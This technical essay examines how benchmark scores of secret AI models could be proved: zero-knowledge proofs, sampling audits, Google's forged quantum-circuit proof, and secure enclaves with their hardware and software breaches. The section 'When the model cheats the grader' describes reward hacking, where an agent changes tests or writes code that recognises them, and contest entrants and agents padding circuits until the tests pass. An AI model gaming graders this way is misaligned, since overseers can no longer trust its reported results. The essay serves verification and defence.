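A developer can estimate the cost of a proof from the cost of running its model. Sable takes about 200 times as long to prove a 4,096-token text as SGLang, a program for running models, takes to read it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the reading time. Models write much more slowly than they read, so the ratio is lower for text the model wrote. Sable's own engine, handling 32 requests at once, writes 412 tokens a second with a 32-billion-parameter model, and proving takes about 12 times as long per token.

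### What happens outside the model

In an agent task, the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the scaffold adds the output to the text that the model reads next. A proof of inference covers the model's part of this loop but does not verify that the computer ran the command correctly.

This leaves an easy way to cheat. Suppose the model fails to repair a training script. The developer reruns the task and slips the correct repair into an error message. The model reads the message, applies the repair and passes. Every token it wrote is a genuine output of the committed model, so the proof is valid. Song states that the proofs do not guarantee that tool outputs are true. *Sable* accepts inserted text as part of the prompt only if the client can check where it came from.

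The developer can hash each command and result as the task proceeds and timestamp the hashes, so that nobody can edit a result later. But the developer could still feed the model a false result during the run and commit to that. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) addresses the same problem in training by adding an independent witness, a device that belongs to the auditor and hashes the traffic between the developer's machines. For an agent benchmark, an outside organisation could run the computer that executes the commands and sign each result.

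The developer could also run the environment inside a zkVM, which proves that a program produced a certain output. This suits tasks with ordinary programs and fixed files, such as repairing a script and running its tests. Hulek and colleagues found that the flexibility of zkVMs comes with larger proofs and higher memory use. A task in which the model spends two hours training another model on GPUs would cost far too much to prove this way.

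A program running in a zkVM can't access the live internet. A benchmark can replace it with a saved collection of pages and commit to the collection in advance, but this makes the task less realistic. A token limit is easy to check by counting tokens, but a four-hour limit is hard to check because a proof doesn't record how much time has passed.

### Who proves the grade?

A grader that is a program can also run in the zkVM. If the grader is another model, the developer can commit to its weights and instructions and prove its grades the same way as the tested model's answers. This adds little to the cost if the grader reads only the final result. At 20,000 tokens a task, grading would add 4 million tokens, or 2%. A grader that reads the whole transcript would roughly double the cost.

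A person's judgement can't be proved. Graders can sign their grades, and the developer can prove that it added them up correctly, but readers still have to trust the graders. This affects the most interesting research tasks, such as working out why an experiment failed, where the answer is an argument that somebody has to read.

### Choosing tokens at random

Models usually pick each token at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. If the developer controls the randomness, it can run a task with a thousand seeds, keep a successful run and produce a valid proof of it.

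The solution is a seed that the developer can't choose. *Sable* hashes a random value from the client, the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the settings, and derives a number for each token from the result. If the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, they cover the ranges from 0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. If the derived number is 0.72, the model has to write the second token, and the proof shows that it did. In Sable's tests, this added less than 0.1 megabytes to the proof and no measurable time.

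For a public benchmark, the client's value could be a public random number that appears after the developer commits to its tasks and model. A developer that dislikes the result can still abandon the run and claim that it crashed, so Sable suggests counting refusals. FlashProve does not check random sampling, so it fits a test in which the model always writes its most likely token.

### The chip and the proof disagree

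AI chips work in *floating point*, which keeps only a few significant digits of each number, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A chip may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its software and how many requests it is handling.

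Most provers use a whole-number version of the model instead. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If disagreements were independent, the two models would write the same 20 tokens in a row only about 5% of the time. After the first difference, the texts diverge. To prove a million-token task with Sable, a developer therefore has to run it on the whole-number model from the start, because Sable can't prove a transcript produced by the developer's usual engine.

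Scores barely change on short questions. Sable's version scored 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, against 88.6% for the original, and 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 83.2%. These results are weak evidence of how it would perform on long tasks, where a slightly worse model has thousands of chances to make a mistake it can't recover from.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a zkVM that imitates the chip's floating-point operations exactly. The developer supplies the intermediate results of the computation, and the zkVM checks a random sample of them, because re-running the computation inside the zkVM would be far too slow. They estimate that a proof of concept is about three years away.

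### Checking a random sample

Sampling could also reduce the amount of proving needed for benchmarks. The developer commits to the full transcripts, a public random number then selects some of the steps, and the developer proves only those. If a share s of the steps is false and the sample has k steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Suppose each of the 200 tasks has 500 steps, where a step is one command from the model and its result. That makes 100,000 steps:

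| False steps | Chance of detection, 300 checked | Chance of detection, 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | almost 100% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | 95% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3% | 26% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because a developer might need only one false step to turn a failure into a pass. Ten false steps could therefore raise the developer's score by five percentage points, and checking 300 steps would almost certainly miss them.

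A better method is to sample whole tasks from those the developer says the model passed. If 10 of the 124 passes are false, fully checking 31 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass. This means proving 31 million tokens instead of 200 million. Sable could prove the 31 million in about nine days on one GPU if the texts were short. This method also requires checking the tools, since the false step may be a doctored error message.

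Someone other than the developer has to make the random choice, and only after the commitment. A developer that derives the choice by hashing, as with Fiat–Shamir, can make unlimited attempts in private, so the check needs more samples. If a provider falsifies half of the computation, 20 independently chosen samples have a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. When the provider derives the sample itself, Song's system assumes it may make up to 2^64 attempts, and so needs 105 samples in each of three groups.

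Song samples small blocks of the computation instead of whole steps and compares each with what the chip actually produced, allowing for rounding, so the provider can keep its normal engine. In tests on five models, the check rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication and related operations. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce and 10 milliseconds to check. The proof is designed to hide the weights, but part of the argument that it does so is still open.

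Song's system is designed to catch companies that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. Such cheating affects most of the computation, so the system's default guarantee applies only when at least half of the work is false. A developer inflating a benchmark score doesn't need to save on computing, so it can pay for the full run and change a few tokens. Song lists this as something the system does not protect against.

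Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) trade more certainty for speed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers of a run in a Merkle tree, then opens those along a randomly chosen path through the network for the client to recompute. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 6 milliseconds and the check took 12, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof. The opened package of about 3.4 megabytes contains actual weights and intermediate values, so each check would reveal a little more of a secret model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also commits to the model's internal values and weights, so that an auditor can check a run with a few proofs without repeating it.

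### Running it again

An auditor who has the weights, the tasks and the random seeds can repeat part of the test. Repeating 31 of the 200 tasks takes about 16% of the compute used in the original run, far less than any proof system needs. But the developer has to trust the auditor with the weights and the tasks, its two most valuable secrets, or keep them inside a secure enclave.

The repeated run won't match exactly unless the software fixes the order of every addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. An auditor can also accept small differences. TOPLOC, for example, hashes features of the model's internal numbers during the original run, and a verifier with the same model checks whether its own numbers are close enough. Song groups TOPLOC with DiFR and SVIP, and notes that such methods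 work only for a verifier who has the weights and can see the full text.

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, found a way for the verifier to avoid running the model. The user hides three extra "sentinel" tokens at random places in the prompt. The sentinels can attend to one another but not to the rest of the prompt, so they don't affect the answer. For each sentinel, the model returns a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the user compares these scores with a list that a trusted party computed earlier from the real model.

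The scores can distinguish a model from closely related versions of it. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between two sets of scores. When they ran the same model under different conditions, the total never exceeded 10.9. A single step of extra training raised it to at least 471, and storing the weights with 8-bit precision raised it to at least 3,499. Switching to another model of the same family raised it to hundreds of thousands. They recommend a cutoff of 15 to 20. The tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters.

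The provider must not know which tokens are the sentinels, or it could run the real model on those three alone. In a 100-token prompt, it would guess all three positions correctly about once in 177,000 tries. If it instead skips half of the tokens at random, it avoids detection about one time in eight on each pass through the model, and an answer takes many passes.

To hide the positions, the user needs a method of *private inference*, which lets the provider run the model on a prompt it can't read. Private inference accounts for nearly all the computation, because the sentinels add only three tokens. A second version of the protocol, which adds noise, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model. The private computation has to run again for every token the model writes, so a million-token task would still be very slow.

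Private inference would suit an evaluator that wants to hide its tasks from the developer, but Pal and colleagues assume that the model's weights are public. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to give the weights to whoever prepares the list of fingerprints, and that party could then run the benchmark itself.

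## Can a valid proof support a false claim?

A zero-knowledge proof can pass every check and still leave readers believing something false. This happened in spring 2026 with a proof from Google about quantum computing. It worked much as a proof of the 62% would, with a public program that examined a secret file and reported how good the file was.

### Google's secret circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much of the traffic on the web. A large enough quantum computer could break it using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has such a machine yet, so researchers estimate how large it would need to be. They design a *quantum circuit*, a list of operations on qubits (the quantum version of bits), and count the qubits and the most resource-intensive operations. These operations are mainly *Toffoli gates*, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1.

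Google's researchers had found circuits that needed far fewer resources and did not want to give them to attackers. But Babbush and Neven argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that estimates without evidence could also do harm, by undermining public confidence in cryptocurrencies. On 31 March, Google therefore announced its estimates with a zero-knowledge proof and kept the circuits secret. Unlike the hashes that Anthropic published a week later for its reports on security flaws, Google's proof showed that the secret circuit files had passed a test.

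In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) prove that they have a circuit with a published hash that uses at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total. They also prove that it correctly performs *point addition*, the step that Shor's algorithm repeats, on 9,024 test inputs. A second circuit needs up to 1,425 qubits but only 2.1 million Toffoli gates. A full attack takes 28 point additions, so the first circuit leads to an estimate of at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates.

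To produce the proof, Google wrote a checking program and ran it in SP1, a zkVM. The program did four things:

1. It hashed the secret circuit and published the hash.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 pseudorandom test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and stopped with an error if an answer was wrong.
4. It counted the qubits and operations and confirmed that they were within the stated limits.

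Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but Google used only types of operation that they can handle.

A circuit that passes all 9,024 random tests can still be wrong on some inputs. If it were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130. Babbush and colleagues therefore claim only that their circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs, which is enough because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors.

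Google published each proof with a *verification key*, a value that identifies the exact compiled program that the proof is about.

### The forged proof

On 17 April, a security company published a proof that passed Google's original verifier and beat both of Google's circuits on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the figures:

| Reported upper limit | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Forged proof |
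|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Keegan Ryan made the forgery by using two of the faults he had found in the checking program, not by discovering anything about quantum computing.

The program did not check that every operation in the secret file was one of the 18 permitted types. If Ryan gave a Toffoli gate an invalid type, the program carried out the gate but did not count it. His circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. The programming language normally guards against such errors, but Google had switched off some of its safety checks, presumably because each extra check increases the computation needed for a proof.

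The program also did not check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. Quantum operations have to be reversible, so intermediate results are hard to erase. Ryan used the same qubit for the inputs and the output, which let him erase it without this difficulty. His "circuit" was therefore an ordinary calculation that no quantum computer could run as written. Even so, his first version needed 1,288 qubits, and he had to combine two published methods for the hardest part of the arithmetic to get below 1,175.

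The cryptography worked as designed. Soundness covers only the claim as written, which was that Google's program had accepted a secret file and reported those numbers. That claim was true, but it was wrong to conclude that the file contained a working quantum circuit. Experts would probably have been suspicious of zero Toffoli gates, but Ryan could have reported any number he liked, and nothing in the proof distinguishes it from a genuine one.

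Google corrected the program and made new proofs. In the revised paper, posted on 15 April, Babbush and colleagues note that they fixed a software bug that had allowed the exploit. The corrected program has a new verification key, so the forged proof no longer passes. Google's scientific claim was unaffected because its real circuits also passed the corrected program. But the original proofs had become almost worthless as evidence, since readers could no longer tell a genuine one from a forgery.

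The circuit hashes also changed, because the new program hashes the circuit files directly, while the old one hashed its own internal copy. Google says the circuits are the same, but outsiders can't confirm this by comparing the hashes. A benchmark developer that has to correct its grader should keep the old commitment or prove that the old and new hashes were computed from the same tasks.

### What the open circuits confirmed

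Two months after Google reported its secret circuits, Schrottenloher (2026) published similar ones. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, released on 1 June, describes one circuit with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million. They need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The code is public, so anyone can build and test them. In Schrottenloher's own tests on random inputs, they failed about as rarely as Google's.

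Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, confirmed the match in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He wrote that the key ideas were the same and that Schrottenloher had worked them out from the Google team's earlier papers.

Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, concluded that the evidence now matched the claim. This is right about the resources an attack needs, because anyone can now see that circuits of this size exist. It is less clearly right about Google's own circuits, because readers still rely on the corrected proof and Gidney's account. This uncertainty hardly matters to someone deciding when to replace elliptic-curve cryptography.

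A false proof would matter for a benchmark, where the claim is about one particular model. If another company's model also solved 124 of the 200 tasks, that would show the score was achievable, but not that the first developer's model had achieved it. Independent work is therefore less likely to expose a false benchmark proof.

Gidney decided that the experiment had not been worth it and wrote, "We should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution attracts more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. These objections are weaker for benchmarks, since a score of 62% gives competitors little help in working out the tasks or the weights.

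### What a benchmark proof depends on

Google's checking program read one file and ran one simulator. A proof of the 62% score would depend on much more code. A parser has to read the model's files and its answers, another program has to translate the model into equations, and a grader has to mark the answers. A fault in any of them could result in a valid proof of a false score.

The developer should therefore publish this code, have outsiders audit it, and freeze it before the test by committing to the verification key. In Google's case, Ryan says he could find the faults only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and clear instructions.

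A benchmark developer can't publish everything, because each of the 200 tasks has its own checks, which may reveal the answer. It could publish the shared code that runs the checks and counts the passes, and let an auditor read the rest in confidence. It could also use the same graders to prove two control results: that a blank answer to every task scores 0, and that the engineers' original solutions score 200. Neither proof has to cover running the model, which avoids most of the computation when the checks are quick to run. The controls would expose carelessly written graders, but not a fault that the developer had hidden on purpose.

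An audit is worthwhile because faults in this kind of software are common. The testing tool in *zkFuzz* (2025) found 85 bugs in 452 real sets of equations for zero-knowledge proofs, and 59 of the bugs were previously unknown. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes 13 more in the tools that turn programs into equations, including seven that affected soundness. zkSecurity, a company that audits such systems, found seven bugs across SP1 and two other zkVMs. Some of those seven were completeness bugs, which can block proofs of true claims but don't help anyone prove a false one.

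Occasionally the proof system itself has a bug. Axiom found one in the verifiers for a system called stwo-cairo, and its AI auditor used it to forge a proof of an incorrect multiplication result. Even a perfect checking program would not have prevented this, because the verifiers accepted a proof of a run that never happened.

### Faults in proofs about models

Tools for proving what a neural network computed can have the same kind of weakness. *Security*, a documentation page for EZKL, the toolkit that South and colleagues used, warns that a verifier can accept a false statement if the proof has too few equations.

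Developers have a reason to use fewer equations, since this can shorten proving time. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, studied networks that EZKL and a similar tool, zkml, had translated. Up to 48.7% of the equations only checked that numbers were within their permitted ranges. Many of these checks repeat what other equations guarantee. Xue and colleagues removed about a quarter of all the equations on average, which cut proving time by a third.

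But removing the wrong checks can give a prover enough freedom to claim an output that the network never produced. Suppose a proof requires x + y = 10 and also checks that x and y are each between 0 and 10. Either range check can be removed if the other remains, because the sum then keeps both numbers in range. If both checks are removed, a prover working modulo 101 could use x = 50 and y = 61, since 111 wraps around to 10. Xue and colleagues' tool therefore removes a check only if the remaining equations imply it.

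Auditing a toolkit for such errors takes time. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) records an 11-week security review. A benchmark developer would still need a separate audit of its own grader.

A company can also attach the wrong description to a valid proof. In *proof validity is not statement validity*, Espejel ran a small test modelled on EZKL in which he altered the claim attached to a proof in seven ways. Checking the proof alone caught only one of the alterations, while also checking the whole statement, including details such as the model and the input, caught all seven. He doesn't consider this a bug in EZKL, because the toolkit proves a calculation and the application has to tie that calculation to a claim. For the 62% figure, the proved statement should include the rule for combining runs as well as the commitments to the weights and the tasks.

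The description can also mislead when every hash is correct. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, showed how a company could pad a small model to make it look like a large one. Some of the added layers pass their input on unchanged, and much of the added width does no useful work. The padded model gives the same answers as the small one, so the company can run the small model and prove that the large one would have given those answers. Gong and colleagues stress that this doesn't break soundness, because the proof doesn't cover the amount of work done. The benchmark score would be correct, but a claim about the size of the model behind it would be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reports that accuracy proofs from an older system, ezDPS, are also open to attack.

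### When the model cheats the grader

Reward hacking can make a score wrong even if the developer is honest and the software works as intended. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might change the tests, or write code that recognises them and returns the expected answers. A proof of the run would still be valid, since the model did produce that work and the grader did pass it.

A public contest on Google's circuit problem shows how people and agents can satisfy a grader without doing the task. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred participants and their AI agents competed to design circuits for point addition. The score to minimize was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. As in Google's program, the grader generated 9,024 test inputs from each circuit's own bytes.

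Entrants could therefore add pairs of operations that cancel out. The circuit would behave exactly as before, but its bytes would change, so the grader would generate new test inputs. An entrant with a slightly faulty circuit could keep changing this padding until the inputs happened to avoid the faults. The circuit may also use fewer Toffoli gates on some inputs than on others, so a lucky set could improve the score even though the circuit was no better.

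Long and colleagues examined 400 accepted entries and found that 19 mainly did this, while about half combined it with a real change. The contest still led to real progress. By 26 July, the best circuit's score was less than half that of Google's circuit, although the contest used a slightly easier version of the problem.

This trick can hide small but measurable errors. Long and colleagues adapted the best circuit for a full attack and tested it on 100,000 random inputs. It gave wrong answers about 0.19% of the time, and the original did no better. A circuit with that error rate would pass 9,024 random tests about once in 30 million tries, and the padding allowed about 280 trillion tries. Hiding a 1% error rate would be infeasible, so the trick doesn't undermine Google's claim of at least 99% accuracy.

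The remedy is to choose the test inputs after the work is finished, in a way the entrant can't influence. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) finalized their circuits before generating fresh inputs. One repaired circuit made no errors on 100,000 of these inputs, though the researchers could still construct others that broke its assumptions. For an engineering task, the developer could write more tests than it needs and use a public random value to select some of them after the model has submitted its work.

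Long and colleagues could identify the 19 entries because the contest's code was public and they could see what each entrant had changed. A zero-knowledge proof of the 62% would keep the model's answers secret, including any that revealed cheating. Someone readers trust would therefore have to read at least a sample of the 124 passes.

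## Can a secure enclave do the job more cheaply?

A zero-knowledge proof of a benchmark score takes far more computing than the test itself, and whoever produces it needs both the weights and the tasks. A *secure enclave* avoids both problems. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. A developer can load its model into the enclave while an outside evaluator loads its tasks, and the test runs at close to normal speed. The hardware signs an *attestation*, a statement of which software is running inside, but this approach requires everyone to trust the hardware.

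### How an enclave run works

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

Suppose an outside evaluator owns the 200 tasks and wants to test a developer's secret model. The run has six steps:

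1. The two sides agree on the software, and on what comes out at the end and who receives it.
2. One side starts the enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
3. The chip signs these hashes, together with a random number that the evaluator has just sent and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old attestation.
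4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.
5. If they match, each side encrypts its secret so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it in.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

A matching hash is useful only if the evaluator knows what the software with that hash does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a joint technical report by Google and its partners in an enclave trial, therefore recommends *reproducible builds*. The source code is public and always compiles to the same bytes, so anyone can rebuild the software and compare hashes, and one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a switch to other software.

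Some of the code may be secret. A developer's program for running its model reveals how the model is built, and an evaluator's grader may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But even secret programs consist mostly of ordinary operations from public libraries, such as adding two grids of numbers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, and a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can't see what the hidden code computes, but can be fairly confident that it won't copy the evaluator's tasks.

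### The Gemini pilot

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements for testing proprietary models were especially poor at protecting the evaluator's secrets.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial of enclaves in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the privacy software PySyft, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The model was GPT-2, which had been public for years, and the test was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The trial helped OpenMined find missing security features, but neither side put a real secret at risk.

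On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google had done this with a proprietary model and unreleased questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation. Two organisations tested it separately:

- AVERI, a nonprofit that works on checking AI systems, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and tried to get help with such things as weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime.
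- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave ran in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Each side could use PySyft to request the attestation, upload its material, and review the other's code. The enclave would not run anything until both sides had approved. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

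In AVERI's test, the enclave protected the production of the model's answers, but the grading depended on people outside it. The answers left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them.

Trask and colleagues publish no scores from either test, so the pilot adds nothing to what outsiders know about Gemini's safety. They also give no price or running time, and their figure for the extra computing, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from the pilot. The main burden turned out to be people's time, because lawyers had to negotiate agreements and engineers had to review code. The pilot is evidence that a leading AI developer and an outside evaluator can agree to put real secrets into one enclave. Trask and colleagues believe it was the first time anyone had done this with a frontier-class proprietary model and another organisation's closed benchmark, though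 they note that MedPerf, MLCommons' platform for medical AI, had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space.

The pilot also fell short of its design. AVERI could not inspect all the code or have it checked against the approved list, because Gemini's software uses proprietary components and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, but they can't reproduce a build exactly because each one includes private signing keys.

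### The developer owned the cloud

The usual argument for enclaves, that a cloud company would have to collude with a chip maker to see a customer's data, assumes that the cloud company has no stake in the data. In the pilot, the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google, which owned the machine they used and supplied its operating system.

In the design that Trask and colleagues recommend, each participant checks the chip maker's signature directly and doesn't have to trust a central service. In the pilot, however, they used Google's services both to sign the attestation and to verify it. They acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google and say that future work will revisit it. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an employer or affiliation, though AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute also have authors on it.

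Isaac and colleagues go further in their announcement and write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. More accurately, Google could not have seen them without subverting its own service or attacking its own hardware.

That is still a real improvement on sending prompts through an ordinary connection, where they may accidentally end up in the developer's logs and later in training data. The pilot's protections make such accidents very unlikely. They are less convincing against a developer determined to cheat, and a contract is not much help there either.

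An evaluator who wants more assurance could ask to use another company's cloud and check the chip maker's signature directly. The developer would then have to put its encrypted weights on a competitor's machines.

### Evidence for people who weren't there

Participants in a run like the pilot can check the attestation before they send anything, but everyone else needs something they can check afterwards. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for this. The enclave hashes the model, the audit program and the test data, runs the test, and signs a statement that links all three hashes to the result. The statement then goes into a public log.

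The developer later serves its model from another enclave, which starts answering only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the customer's prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good safety score could show the statement to a regulator.

This kind of attestation could support nearly the same claim about the 62% result as a zero-knowledge proof, namely that a model with a certain hash passed 124 tasks from a set with a certain hash, under a certain grader. It could also cover more of an agent task. If the scaffold and the computer that carries out the model's commands are inside the enclave too, the developer can't insert the correct fix into an error message partway through the task.

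Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which at the time couldn't use graphics chips, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, text summaries and toxic conversations.

| | Enclave | Same processor power, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
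|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge test, correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7, but their table shows that this is for the processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics chip. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. It reduced the speed by only a tenth. The lower knowledge score has little to do with the enclave, since the compressed model did about as badly outside it.

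At these rates, the 200 million tokens in the example would cost $11,600 and take one machine more than three years, even with such a small model. The same tokens would cost $240 on the graphics chip.

### What the protection costs on modern hardware

Later graphics chips have a confidential mode that removes most of that overhead. *TRUCE*, a 2024 proposal for private benchmarks, compares speeds with and without protection on H100 chips. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one test item took 53.0 milliseconds without protection and 53.5 milliseconds in an enclave, an overhead of about 1%. The overhead was about 18% for a much smaller model.

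The same comparison included *secure multi-party computation*, a cryptographic method in which each side keeps its secret on its own machine and the two machines exchange scrambled messages until they have the result. Both this method and an enclave work when an evaluator holds the tasks and a developer holds the model, but this method doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. However, each item took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as without protection. The full test of 5,153 items would have sent about 199,000 gigabytes between the two machines, compared with 26 gigabytes for the enclave, which receives the model and the data only once.

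Secure multi-party computation has other drawbacks for secret models. Both sides have to know the model's architecture. The version in *TRUCE* also assumes that both sides follow the protocol, which a developer with an interest in the score might not do.

The largest model in these experiments is GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, ran it on eight H200 graphics chips with Tinfoil, a company that provides enclaves. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of support for multiple graphics chips as a limitation. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, reports that the confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal use.

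Pour Demain also wanted auditors to be able to inspect the model while it ran, by copying out the numbers that pass between its layers. With this inspection, the slowdown was 33.4%. The graphics chip calculates at full speed in confidential mode, but all data passing between it and the main processor must be encrypted. Normally, the software records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them with a single instruction. The inspection tool requires the processor to issue each operation separately, which creates far more traffic to encrypt. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid part of this.

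Tinfoil has a product to sell, but its figures are consistent with those in *TRUCE*. The largest frontier models will be harder to run in secure enclaves, because a model with several trillion parameters needs a cluster of machines with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues describe this as their next milestone.

### The chip, its maker and its owner

All enclave users have to trust the processor's maker, because the lowest layers of software, inside the processor itself, are closed source and nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that the danger is limited because the attestation identifies the version of these layers, so an evaluator can refuse one with known faults. They also note that every customer gets the same version, so a cloud company can't give one victim a special one.

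Users also have to trust whoever can open the machine. In October 2025, a group of mostly academic researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 placed between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered the keys that fully updated Intel machines use for attestation, and read secrets out of an AMD enclave. With a stolen Intel key, an attacker can sign a convincing attestation for software that isn't in an enclave at all. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection for graphics chips. These results are hard to reconcile with Trask and colleagues' statement that an operator who physically inspected the memory would find nothing readable, or with Schnabl and colleagues' claim that their design resists physical attackers.

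Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent attacks by someone with physical access. That position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, whose data sits in a guarded building and is of little interest to the building's owner. But a developer that runs its own 200 tasks on its own machine has physical access and also benefits from a false score. An attestation from the developer's own data centre should therefore carry little weight unless an outsider controls access to the machine. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if a chip's secrets leak, but they do not discuss these attacks.

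### When the agreed code has a hole in it

If the software inside an enclave is vulnerable, attackers can get in without touching the hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews several recent cases of this at companies that sell access to AI models in enclaves.

NEAR AI ran its models with SGLang, a common program whose administrative function for updating a model's weights can execute code contained in the data it receives. NEAR AI had never set a password for this function. Another program was supposed to block outsiders from such functions, but it had a bug. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used the two faults together to run malicious code inside the enclave. The hardware worked correctly throughout, and its attestations accurately identified the vulnerable software.

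The code and its hashes were public, so anyone could have looked for that hole. A company called teemoon did, and reported in August that the administrative functions had no password, but it missed the two faults that the attacker used. In a separate case, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness in the encryption of a service called Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

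At Phala, another provider, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An evaluator should be able to catch this kind of mistake if it checks the attestation every time before sending its tasks.

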